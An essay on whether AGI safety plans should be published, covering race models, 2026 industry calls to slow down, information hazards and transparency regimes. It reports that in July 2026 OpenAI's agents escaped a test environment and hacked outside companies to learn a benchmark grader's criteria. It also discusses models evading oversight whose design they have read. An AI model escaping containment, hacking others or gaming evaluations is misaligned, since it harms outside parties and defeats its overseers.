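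If each team learns its own capability, in equilibrium it sets its safety at half that capability, because a weak team can win only by taking risks. Even a team with the highest possible capability is then no safer than one that doesn't know its capability, and every weaker team is less safe. The more capable team always wins. Its capability is the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk rises to 2/3.

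If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead in capability. That lead averages 1/3, so the risk is again 2/3. The same formulas give quite different results when capability matters more (a higher μ) or when the teams dislike each other less.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
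| **Full enmity, μ = 1** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Full enmity, μ = 2** | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| **Half enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1** | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but developers can no longer choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that situation because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now test their own models constantly and can try any model that a rival releases. Realistically, they can only choose whether to share their remaining knowledge or keep it private, and the model's case against openness is much weaker in that comparison. With full enmity, sharing makes no difference to safety at μ = 1 and is somewhat less safe at μ = 2, but with half the enmity it is safer.

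Enmity also has a large effect by itself. If openness halved it, two teams that knew everything about each other would run a risk of 5/12, lower than the 1/2 for two teams that knew nothing about each other and had full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and noted that secrecy can make trust harder to build. No one knows whether publishing a plan would halve the enmity between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and publishing could increase it if the plan accused someone.

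A plan also mainly describes what teams intend to do, whereas the teams in the model cannot announce or promise anything. A leader can use information about capability to work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. But if it learns that the other team does not intend to cut safety, it may not need to give up any.

In the basic case, both teams would benefit from a mutual promise of safety. Two ignorant teams that choose s = 1/2 each expect a payoff of 1/4, since each wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins. If both chose total safety, each would expect 1/2. One team could still gain by cheating, but its best move, cutting its safety to about 0.82, would only raise its payoff from 0.50 to about 0.54. Even a fairly modest penalty might therefore deter cheating, if someone could check the level of safety.

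In practice, a plan that states companies' intentions will also reveal something about their capabilities. If a company promises to pause when its models can do most of its AI research, its rivals will know when it pauses that its models have reached that point. Verifying that companies keep such promises can also reveal their capabilities. A company could limit this by letting outside evaluators see the details and report only whether it kept its promise.

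*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and technology companies. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. The companies generally ended up in a race, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation usually required a government to step in. Even after players had agreed to slow down and work on safety, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common.

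Good endings nevertheless almost always involved coordination between players with strong reasons to compete. These findings come from three facilitators' memories of a game designed to include a race, so they are weak evidence of how often real companies would cheat. They do suggest that a published promise will not raise p much unless somebody can check that it is being kept.

### Public calls to slow down in 2026

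In 2026 several developers' leaders tried something close to this in public. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not for a slowdown at that time. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and employees of rival companies also signed the letter.

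A scientist risks less by signing with a thousand others than by speaking out alone. The statement showed that senior people at competing companies wanted the option to slow down, but it gave a rival much weaker evidence that any of those companies would pause, since no company said what it would do or when.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the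 first step on its own, but the other two depended on rivals and governments.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. We would expect such a quick response if each leader had privately wanted to slow down and had been waiting for the others to say so. But there could also be a simpler explanation, which is that everyone had been thinking about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a bad enough scare can make a company stop without any plan. Endorsing a slower pace on social media is also much easier than slowing down.

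Some readers distrusted the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leader that slows down together with its rivals may keep its lead, so the rivals have reason to suspect self-interest even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A plan written with those rivals, or by people who own no part of any developer, would be less open to this suspicion.

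A lawsuit followed within a week. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On 18 September, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argued that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that customers would get less for their money.

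In a fuller version of the AP story, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cited the July statement as early evidence of coordination. They objected to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down on its own.

The suit's allegations are unproven and may fail, but they bear directly on the main argument for an open plan. Public statements relieve the fear of pausing alone by showing each company that the others will probably join in, and the plaintiffs treat those same statements as signs of an illegal deal. A promise to pause if others do looks even more like an offer to make such a deal. Company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less, which would lower p again. The legal risk should be lower if outsiders or a government write the plan and each company decides separately whether to adopt it, but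 the plaintiffs cited the July signatories' request even though it was addressed to the government.

The White House gave decision-makers some political cover on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. According to Basu, it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company head could now defend the cost of outside evaluators by pointing to the president. The accord also relieved pressure on officials, which is not necessarily good. Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and an official who agrees with him has an excuse to do nothing more. Amodei, however, called the accord only a start.

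Two months later Anthropic unilaterally slowed one part of its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave two main reasons, to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

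Anthropic's six-week delay of its big training run looks like a counterexample to the pausing game, in which a company that doesn't trust its rivals won't stop first. But the delay may have set Anthropic back much less than a real pause would. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Most of the six weeks is not lost because research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

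Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, because it slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If the law required a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants, the first delay would be about two months and the second three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model. Still, they show why a plan should specify what a pause stops, since six weeks without pretraining could matter less than two weeks without using the newest model for research.

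A rival also learns little about whether Anthropic would give up its lead from a delay that sets the company back only a few days. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought this was too harsh, because Anthropic was making other sacrifices at the same time, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Anthropic also announced the delay after it had begun, so no other developer had a chance to make a matching promise beforehand. Now that the month is public, Anthropic will face questions in January if its security is not ready, although the words "at least" leave it room to wait longer.

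Amodei's statements about pausing may confuse a rival too. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. In November, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. One can reconcile the two, for instance by reading the June statement as referring to a short pause that everyone could check. But a rival estimating p would still have to guess which one Anthropic would follow under pressure.

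Lifland would accept the disadvantage of pausing first. He and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A Chinese official could read this conditional plan in advance. Pausing first scores 0 in the pausing game if nobody follows, so the plan depends on the signal being strong enough to change China's choice before the United States loses its lead.

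Amodei puts more faith in adding pressure than in removing it. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company publicly adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing out. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race faster towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. Publishing a plan could encourage better safety without speeding up the race, since a company does not need to be in the lead to publish one, and Amodei accepts that a company further back can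 still have some influence.

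## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Most people who ask for public plans, including Bensinger and Hobbhahn, accept that some parts should stay private. Planners still have to decide which parts are sensitive. They need to withhold details that may help someone do harm while publishing enough for others to check the plan.

### Information hazards and kinds of openness

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, catalogued the risks that come from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Sometimes the danger lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be enough, because a skilled reader can work out the details and may try harder after learning that somebody else has succeeded. Even repeating public information can create what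 Bostrom called an attention hazard, because an adversary has many options to search through and a well-meant list of a society's worst weaknesses shortens the search.

An AGI plan could create all of these hazards. Its writers might include the settings of a training run, mention that a cheap new training method works, or rank the ways a terrorist group could misuse AI. Deleting the technical details would remove the training settings but leave the other two.

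True information can also hurt the people who release it. Bostrom cites evidence that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the Fed decided to publish detailed transcripts of their meetings. People writing a shared plan might hold back in the same way if every remark went online. Publishing information can also weaken a threat. Suppose a government warns that it will resume AI development if talks with a rival fail. Nobody would take the warning seriously if the government also published a memo showing that it could not afford to resume.

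Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm. Suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. And the people who decide what stays secret often gain from secrecy. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders, access to classified information is the main source of their power.

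In a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom treated openness as several separate choices. A developer can disclose its goals and plans while withholding its code, or publish its science without disclosing its plans.

Bostrom was most worried about openness in science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when advanced AI arrives. The leader then cannot pause without losing its lead. He imagined a safety method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with an eight-month lead could do this work and still launch first, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI slower or less capable.

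He saw openness about goals and plans much more favorably. It tends to help projects whose goals appeal to many people, and rivals who expect to share in a project's success have less reason to cut back on safety to beat it. He also thought it would help society prepare for advanced AI, and pointed out that this benefit requires openness about plans and capabilities but not technical details. The case for a public plan therefore doesn't depend on the case for publishing research.

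Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers get constant feedback on how well their AI performs but much less on whether it is safe. They can therefore fool themselves more easily about safety, and have more to gain from outside critics. He was undecided about openness about capabilities, which helps governments see when to step in but can make a race worse, as it does in some versions of the race model.

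These categories overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its quality as a product, so a developer that publishes the method helps its rivals with both. Withholding research raises an equally old fear. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed that many people are justifiably afraid of a few people holding the power to create AGI and choose its values.

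### Who might misuse a plan

Objections to publishing a plan usually concern a particular reader, such as a rival developer. A rival might find technical hints in the plan, or speed up after learning that it is behind. The writers can leave out most technical hints, since a plan can require a test before launch without describing how the model was trained. It is harder to avoid alarming a rival, because the plan may have to name the milestone that alarms it.

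Some readers of a public plan may want to break its rules, such as a company with a secret training run. A detailed account of the inspections would help that company hide the run. The usual solution is to publish that a measure exists, who carries it out and what happens to violators, but keep the details private. Tax authorities, for example, announce that they audit returns but don't publish how they choose which ones to audit.

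Some rules work just as well when everyone knows them. Suppose inspectors visit 10 of 100 data centres each month, chosen at random. Even if everyone knows this, each data centre still faces a 10% chance of a visit every month and a 72% chance of at least one over a year. Publishing next month's list would tell the other 90 that they won't be inspected that month. The inspectors should therefore publish the rule and keep the list secret. If an inspection system would fail once people knew how it worked, one disgruntled employee could ruin it by leaking the design, so its designers should fix that weakness even if they publish nothing.

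AI systems may also read the plan, since developers train them on huge amounts of public text, which may include plans for overseeing later models. If a model has acquired goals that its developers did not intend, their checks could be less informative if it knows what they are looking for. Overseeing an untrustworthy AI may be like playing rock-paper-scissors, where a player who announces a move in advance will lose. In that case, planners would want to keep some of the oversight unpredictable.

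This worry became less speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies. They were trying to work out how a benchmark's grader would judge them, according to an investigation described in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). But if agents will break into other companies' systems to find such information, keeping it off the internet will not protect it for long. A capable model might also guess much of an unpublished plan.

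Secrecy would also harm safety research, because many people entered the field by reading open forums, and researchers improve their ideas by arguing about them there. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the specifics of tests and audits and publish everything else. Most of a plan is about what people and institutions should do, so this would remove only a small part.

The planners lose outside criticism of whatever they withhold, but they can recover some of it by showing the private parts to a few outsiders. The July investigation worked this way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment and agreed in advance on seven questions to answer. METR published their findings on 26 August in an account of more than 90 pages. OpenAI could redact it, but the three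 stated that the company cut nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, which is still better than having to rely on OpenAI alone.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once opposed openness about AGI development because he expected somebody to win the resulting race by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He explained why he had changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

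Part of the reason was that he had come to expect rivals to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project even if the American public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo had also underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He expects that, by default, a company would keep AGI secret for some months while using it to automate its own research. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. If they misjudged the system, nobody else would be able to notice. If they judged it correctly, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and he now thinks even good people would be tempted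 to abuse it.

Finally, he had thought of openness too simply, with published weights and code at one extreme and near-total secrecy at the other. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, scientists can study them, and terrorists cannot get the weights. He would like chief executives to promise that they won't train AGI in secret, and companies and governments to adopt reporting duties such as these:

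- Once a company's models reach a stated score on certain benchmarks, it publishes its best internal results on all the capabilities that matter.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model that the company still uses internally, so that they can look for flaws and work on alignment.
- The company publishes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its systems are safe enough, and keeps it up to date. The public can comment on it, and employees can criticise it online without asking permission.

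Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner and that companies would have to behave very differently than they would by default. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the first drawback. In his view, Chinese spies would already have told their government most of what a company published, and a safety case doesn't help anyone build AI faster. He expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking safety cases and studying the models. The same small group would still decide, but many more people could tell them when they were wrong. He is not confident about any of this, and is less sure of the particular duties than of his general change of view.

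Kokotajlo's claim that rivals will find out anyway rests heavily on one historical case. A spy service may also get an incomplete picture, or get it late, and a criminal group has no spy service. He also claims that rivals will race as hard as they can whatever they learn. If so, announcing a milestone does little harm, but publishing a promise to pause is also of little use, because rivals will not slow down in response. Kokotajlo can accept this, since he thinks a serious slowdown needs an international agreement.

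His argument about power does not depend on how rivals react. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* makes a constitutional version of it, warning that companies could build world-changing systems almost entirely in secret. If only the companies and perhaps a few senior officials knew about them, it says, the imbalance of power would be "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

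### Four regimes for AI research

A year later, Kokotajlo and his colleagues went further in *Plan A*, which would force AI labs to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). They compared four regimes for handling the research itself, which goes well beyond publishing a plan. Even the most secretive regime could have a public rulebook.

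Each regime had to let the United States and China verify their deal without trusting each other, protect model weights from hostile states, and let ordinary customers keep using leading models. The AI Futures Project also guessed what share of new algorithms would leak under each regime.

| Regime | What people outside can see | Share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| **Total research transparency** | Nearly all code, experiments and training runs, almost immediately | About 67% |
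| **Filtered transparency** | Reports that both governments approve, with some parts removed | About 47% |
| **Algorithmic security** | Very little, because researchers and auditors cannot leave the data centre or send information out | About 14% |
| **Shutdown** | Declarations of computing power and the results of physical inspections | None, because large-scale research stops |

Under total research transparency, anyone could buy computing time in a research data centre and run experiments on the newest models, much as the company's own researchers do. Weights, some training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would go into a database that no human can view directly. Everything else could leave through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for access at auction. Everything sent out would also go into a free public database. The limit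 protects the weights because a terabyte would take more than eleven days to send, even if nothing else used the channel.

Under filtered transparency, algorithms leak mainly through researchers, who still remember them when they go home at night. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers on site, but the rest of the world must then trust the auditors confined with them. A shutdown avoids this problem, but it would also prevent the research that the AI Futures Project wants to continue under supervision.

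The percentages are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts and would like experts to improve them. If the guesses are about right, filtered transparency looks like a bad trade-off. It reduces leaks by only 20 percentage points compared with full publication, but stops most of the world's scientists from checking the evidence behind a safety case.

The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency mainly because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which algorithms to ban. If research stays secret, the experts with the latest information work for the companies the government is trying to regulate. Officials could ask rival companies to check one another, but every company would have reasons to oppose industry-wide rules. If the research is public, a university, a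 court or a rival government can write its own analysis.

Openness would also reduce the reward for dangerous shortcuts. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, because this makes bad behaviour easier to spot. But each company has a reason to explore methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a competitor develops them first. If all research were public, each company could see that no competitor was exploring these methods, and would know that rivals could copy any advantage it gained.

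A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum thread that announced the plan, thought this overlooked the advantage of being first. Bostrom had argued similarly in 2017 that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its inventor can have a temporary monopoly even if everyone is free to use it. Public research would therefore weaken the incentive without removing it. Another drawback, according to the AI Futures Project, is that companies might avoid research that makes their models look bad if they could not hide the results.

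How much leaks matter depends on who has enough chips to use them. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the plan, repeat the claim that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

Even if that is true, it may not be reassuring. Suppose algorithms become 100 times more efficient while the deal is in force. If we measure progress on a logarithmic scale, a project that learns 67% of it becomes 100^0.67, or about 22, times more efficient. A secret project with that much of the progress and all the untraced chips could do about 33% of what all of today's chips can do with today's algorithms. With 14% of the progress, it could do about 3%. At 67%, the open projects would still be about 300 times more powerful than the secret one, but the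 equivalent of a third of today's computing power might be enough to build something very dangerous.

The AI Futures Project mainly proposes limiting how many new algorithms anyone invents. If the deal held progress to a factor of ten, the secret project would reach only about 7% with total transparency. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Its choice of regime depends on that question, so its recommendation is less secure than its reasons for disliking secrecy.

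### Support, doubts and the problem of undoing it

Ajeya Cotra supports total research transparency but doubts that it will happen. She almost certainly wrote the post that explains why, *Total research transparency would be nice*. It first appeared on Planned Obsolescence, a blog written mostly by Cotra and Kelsey Piper, and the post's author has a day job at METR, where Cotra works.

Her support comes from experience. When METR asked companies about the risks of their models for a report earlier in 2026, it had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific danger, so it had no way to discover problems nobody had thought of. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the answers, and outsiders raised a range of new considerations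 once they could join in. With total transparency, researchers could examine the information before deciding what was relevant.

Her doubts are political, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside audits instead, and is especially keen on placing evaluators inside companies. The AI Futures Project also expects leading companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose its proposal.

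Another objection is that publication can't be undone, which would be true even if everyone agreed to publish. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* noticed that serious people recommend both opening up AI research and hardening it against theft, and concluded that nobody really knows which is right. The commenter would therefore prefer a plan that people can amend later. One risk raised in the same thread is that someone might use a newly published technique to make an existing open-weight model far more dangerous, and nobody could recall either the technique or the model.

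Withholding information at first therefore has some value, because it keeps the option to publish later. But waiting can be irreversible too. Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a leading capability first exists and when the public hears of it. If a company makes its most important choices about AGI in those months, a safety case that it publishes afterwards comes too late for anyone to object.

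The objection is also much weaker for a plan than for research. A government that regrets publishing an inspection schedule can write a new one, but it cannot make people forget a published algorithm. Planners can therefore take more risks in publishing the parts they could change after a mistake.

### Sorting the parts of a plan

In a hypothetical plan, several developers agree to pause for six months once an AI system can do most of a lab's research, and inspectors check that they have stopped. The plan's writers could sort its contents as follows.

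| Part of the plan | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals**, including what the pause is for and what would end it | Publish | Rivals can see what they would gain by joining, and learn nothing about how to build AI. |
| **Trigger**, the test score that starts the pause | Publish the score, but not the test questions | Other developers cannot match a promise they cannot see. A model that has trained on the questions could get a misleading score. |
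| **Named duties**, such as who must order the pause | Publish | If the pause does not happen, everyone knows whom to ask. |
| **Safety case** for resuming work | Publish, with any cuts marked | Developers can easily fool themselves about safety, so outside critics are especially useful here. |
| **Budgets** | Summarise | Total spending on safety shows whether the promise is serious, but a detailed budget could reveal the size and date of the next training run. |
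| **Inspection methods** | Summarise | People need to know who inspects, with what powers and with what results. The details would mostly help someone to hide. |
| **Drafting discussions** | Summarise | Readers need the main objections and the answers to them, but contributors may stop disagreeing if every remark is public. |
| **Known security flaws** | Withhold until somebody fixes them | A list of open flaws would show attackers where to start. Publishing them afterwards lets others avoid the same mistake. |
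| **Model weights** | Withhold | A thief would have the system itself, and nobody could recall the copies. |

Whether to publish the test score that triggers a pause is the most debatable of these decisions. A developer that knows the exact score could try to stay just below it and keep working. Keeping the score secret would be worse, because the other developers would have to guess whether the pause had begun. Using several tests and letting independent evaluators choose new questions each time can make a published score harder to game.

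Budgets could reasonably go one row higher or lower in the table. A government that spends public money on the plan owes taxpayers more detail than a company owes its competitors. Old budgets reveal little about the next training run, so the writers could publish them in full after a year or two.

The writers should not decide alone what to withhold, since they will be tempted to hide whatever would embarrass them. They could publish a list that gives, for every withheld item, the reason for withholding it, the name of an outsider who has read it and a date for reconsidering the decision. A reader would then know that a section on security flaws existed and that somebody independent had seen it. If the section were still on the list two years later, the reader could ask why nobody had fixed the flaws.

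## What the plan has to contain

A plan has to assign particular actions to particular people. According to BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan*, a checklist from an organisation that runs AI safety courses, most AI safety plans are lists of goals or vague principles. BlueDot wants a set of actions that specifies who does what, when, how and why, including the motives of whoever has to act. "Solve alignment" is not a plan in this sense, because it doesn't specify who has to do it or by when.

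Emergency planners have written documents like this for decades. *The plan experiment* uses two American ones as models: the National Response Framework and the National Incident Management System (NIMS).

### What the emergency plans specify

The newcomer on the EA Forum wanted a plan for AI with a short summary in which readers could "double click" on any part for more detail. The National Response Framework, the American federal plan for disasters, has similar layers. A base document sets out principles and roles that a mayor or a charity can follow, annexes cover functions such as transport, and a separate operational plan covers how federal agencies work together. The framework replaced an older federal plan in 2008, after Hurricane Katrina. FEMA (2019), the federal disaster agency, announced the fourth edition on 30 October 2019, with lessons from the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017.

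Under the framework, the lowest level of government that can cope with an incident handles it. In a flood example from FEMA's *Course Overview*, local crews first rescue stranded residents with help from neighbouring towns. When the water spreads and the neighbours need their own crews, the town asks the state for help. After a levee breaks, the state turns to other states under a mutual-aid agreement, and finally to the federal government.

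For that last request, the governor must first activate the state's own emergency plan. The governor then sends the request to FEMA's regional administrator with an account of the resources the state is using, an estimate of the help it needs, and a promise that state and local governments will pay their share. The regional administrator makes a recommendation to the head of FEMA, who makes one to the president through the Secretary of Homeland Security. The president can skip these steps in extraordinary circumstances. After declaring a disaster, the president appoints a federal coordinating officer to run the federal response.

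The framework also divides federal help into 15 functions. Each has a coordinator that keeps preparations going between disasters, one or more primary agencies with the most authority or resources, and support agencies with particular skills. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency coordinates the response to oil and hazardous materials, so that responsibility is already settled when a chemical spill happens.

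NIMS supplies the working rules. FEMA's *Lesson 3* lists 14 of them, and several would suit an AGI plan:

- Everyone uses the same names for the same jobs, equipment and places. This is harder than it sounds: FEMA's own course has a note admitting that the framework gets the name of one part of NIMS wrong.
- Each person reports to only one supervisor, so nobody receives conflicting orders.
- When several agencies have authority over an incident, their representatives agree on one set of objectives, and each agency keeps its own powers.
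- A commander who hands over to another briefs the successor, and everybody working on the incident hears about the change.

Neither document creates many powers of its own. The *National Response Framework* (third edition, 2016) states that it is not intended to alter the authority agencies already have under other laws. Much of the equivalent law for AGI does not exist, so if the plan requires an inspector to enter a data centre, it must also name the law or contract that would permit entry and who will get it passed or signed.

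### Acting before the emergency

The National Response Framework is always in effect, and officials can start using parts of it before an expected event. But it covers only response, and the government has separate frameworks for prevention, protection, mitigation and recovery. An AGI plan would have to cover all five, including protection, such as guarding model weights, and mitigation, such as making hospitals harder to hack.

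Waiting for a request for help would work badly for AGI. The mayor of a flooded town wants help and everyone can see the flood, but a company whose model has started deceiving its staff may prefer that nobody finds out. The plan therefore needs a duty to report, and somebody outside the company who can start the response without being asked. The framework's treatment of nuclear power is a closer precedent. Federal regulations require nuclear plant owners to keep emergency plans and to carry out assessments, notifications and training.

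Starting at the local level does not suit AGI either, because people all over the world may use the same model. The 2016 text concedes in a footnote that a pandemic or cyber event may not stay in one area, and that any level of government might end up managing it. An AGI plan should specify in advance who leads.

An AGI plan differs most from a disaster plan in its triggers, the observable events that start an action. Federal disaster aid depends largely on damage that exceeds what a state can handle. An AGI plan has to act on test results, thefts and odd behaviour before there is much damage, so it will sometimes act on false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and developers test 20 safe models a year. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is 64%. If every alarm stopped all AI development for six months, developers would soon abandon the plan. The plan can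 still use tiered response, but the tiers should depend on the strength of the evidence. The first response should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, and more drastic steps should require more evidence.

Emergency planners also rehearse when there is no emergency. Medical planners in Boston treated big public events, such as the marathon, as "planned disasters" and ran them under a joint command. FEMA credits this preparation with helping to save lives when bombs went off at the 2013 race. AI developers could likewise use each model launch to practise withdrawing the model.

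### The end state and the theory of victory

An AGI plan needs a theory of victory, which is an account of the end state it aims for and why its steps would be enough to reach it. Emergency planners can define success as getting a town back to normal, but an AGI plan has no normal to return to.

A good test of such a theory is the newcomer's question of whether AI would be safe if every step succeeded completely. Suppose every developer observes the hypothetical six-month pause and inspectors confirm it. Six months later, the developers start again with the same systems and the same rivals. The plan fails the test unless somebody used the pause to make AI safer and the plan includes what happens if that work is unfinished.

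BlueDot similarly thinks a plan should cover at least misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control, apply worldwide until the danger has passed, and deal with people who refuse to take part. The newcomer's rough sketch listed slightly different problems (misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and included a way to enforce the solutions globally.

A plan such as "every government agrees to stop" would easily pass the test and still be hopeless. BlueDot therefore also asks that a plan be feasible, which it says generally rules out plans that need people to act significantly against their own interests. This seems a little too strict, because laws often make companies act against their interests. It would be fairer to require that a plan include the steps that change those interests.

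A plan's chance of success depends heavily on how its steps fit together. If technical safety, careful deployment decisions, and coordination between developers each have an independent 50% chance of success, a plan that needs all three has a 12.5% chance, while a plan that can succeed with any two has a 50% chance. Some people who favour this three-part approach think great success in one area can partly make up for weakness in another, although each area needs some progress. A theory of victory should make clear which of these cases it assumes.

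Others doubt that a theory of victory is necessary. A founder needs a plan because nobody starts a company by doing nothing, but if humanity has a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much more effort, a playbook of moves that each reduce the risk might be enough. However, the moves in a playbook can undo one another. For example, building the strongest models first may help a careful developer influence its rivals, but it also makes a joint pause harder to arrange. Agreeing on an end state gives people a reason to choose one move over the other.

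### The remaining parts

The hypothetical pause also shows why a plan should give probabilities for its assumptions. Suppose its writers think there is an 80% chance that dangerous AI will need huge data centres, a 70% chance that evaluators can tell when AI does most of a lab's research, and a 60% chance that the United States and China will both prefer a joint pause. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 34%. There is about a two in three chance that a different course will be needed, so the writers have to write the branches as carefully as the main plan.

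Each branch needs a sign that an assumption has failed and an instruction for what to do next. For example, if somebody trained a dangerous model on a few scattered machines, the instruction might be to move money and staff from inspecting big data centres to the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

Assumptions can also fail gradually. The newcomer worried that more efficient training would make dangerous projects hard to spot, and cited an estimate that the computing power needed falls about threefold a year. After four years at that rate, a fixed cap on computing power would permit a model that originally needed 81 times the cap. A plan with a cap therefore needs a timetable for lowering it, or an official with the power to lower it.

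The plan should assign duties to named offices, with deputies, because any company can ignore an instruction addressed to "the industry". FEMA's division of roles would work well. Under it, if someone stole a model's weights, a coordinator would already have contact lists and have run drills, a national cybersecurity agency would lead the response, and cloud companies would search their machines for the stolen model.

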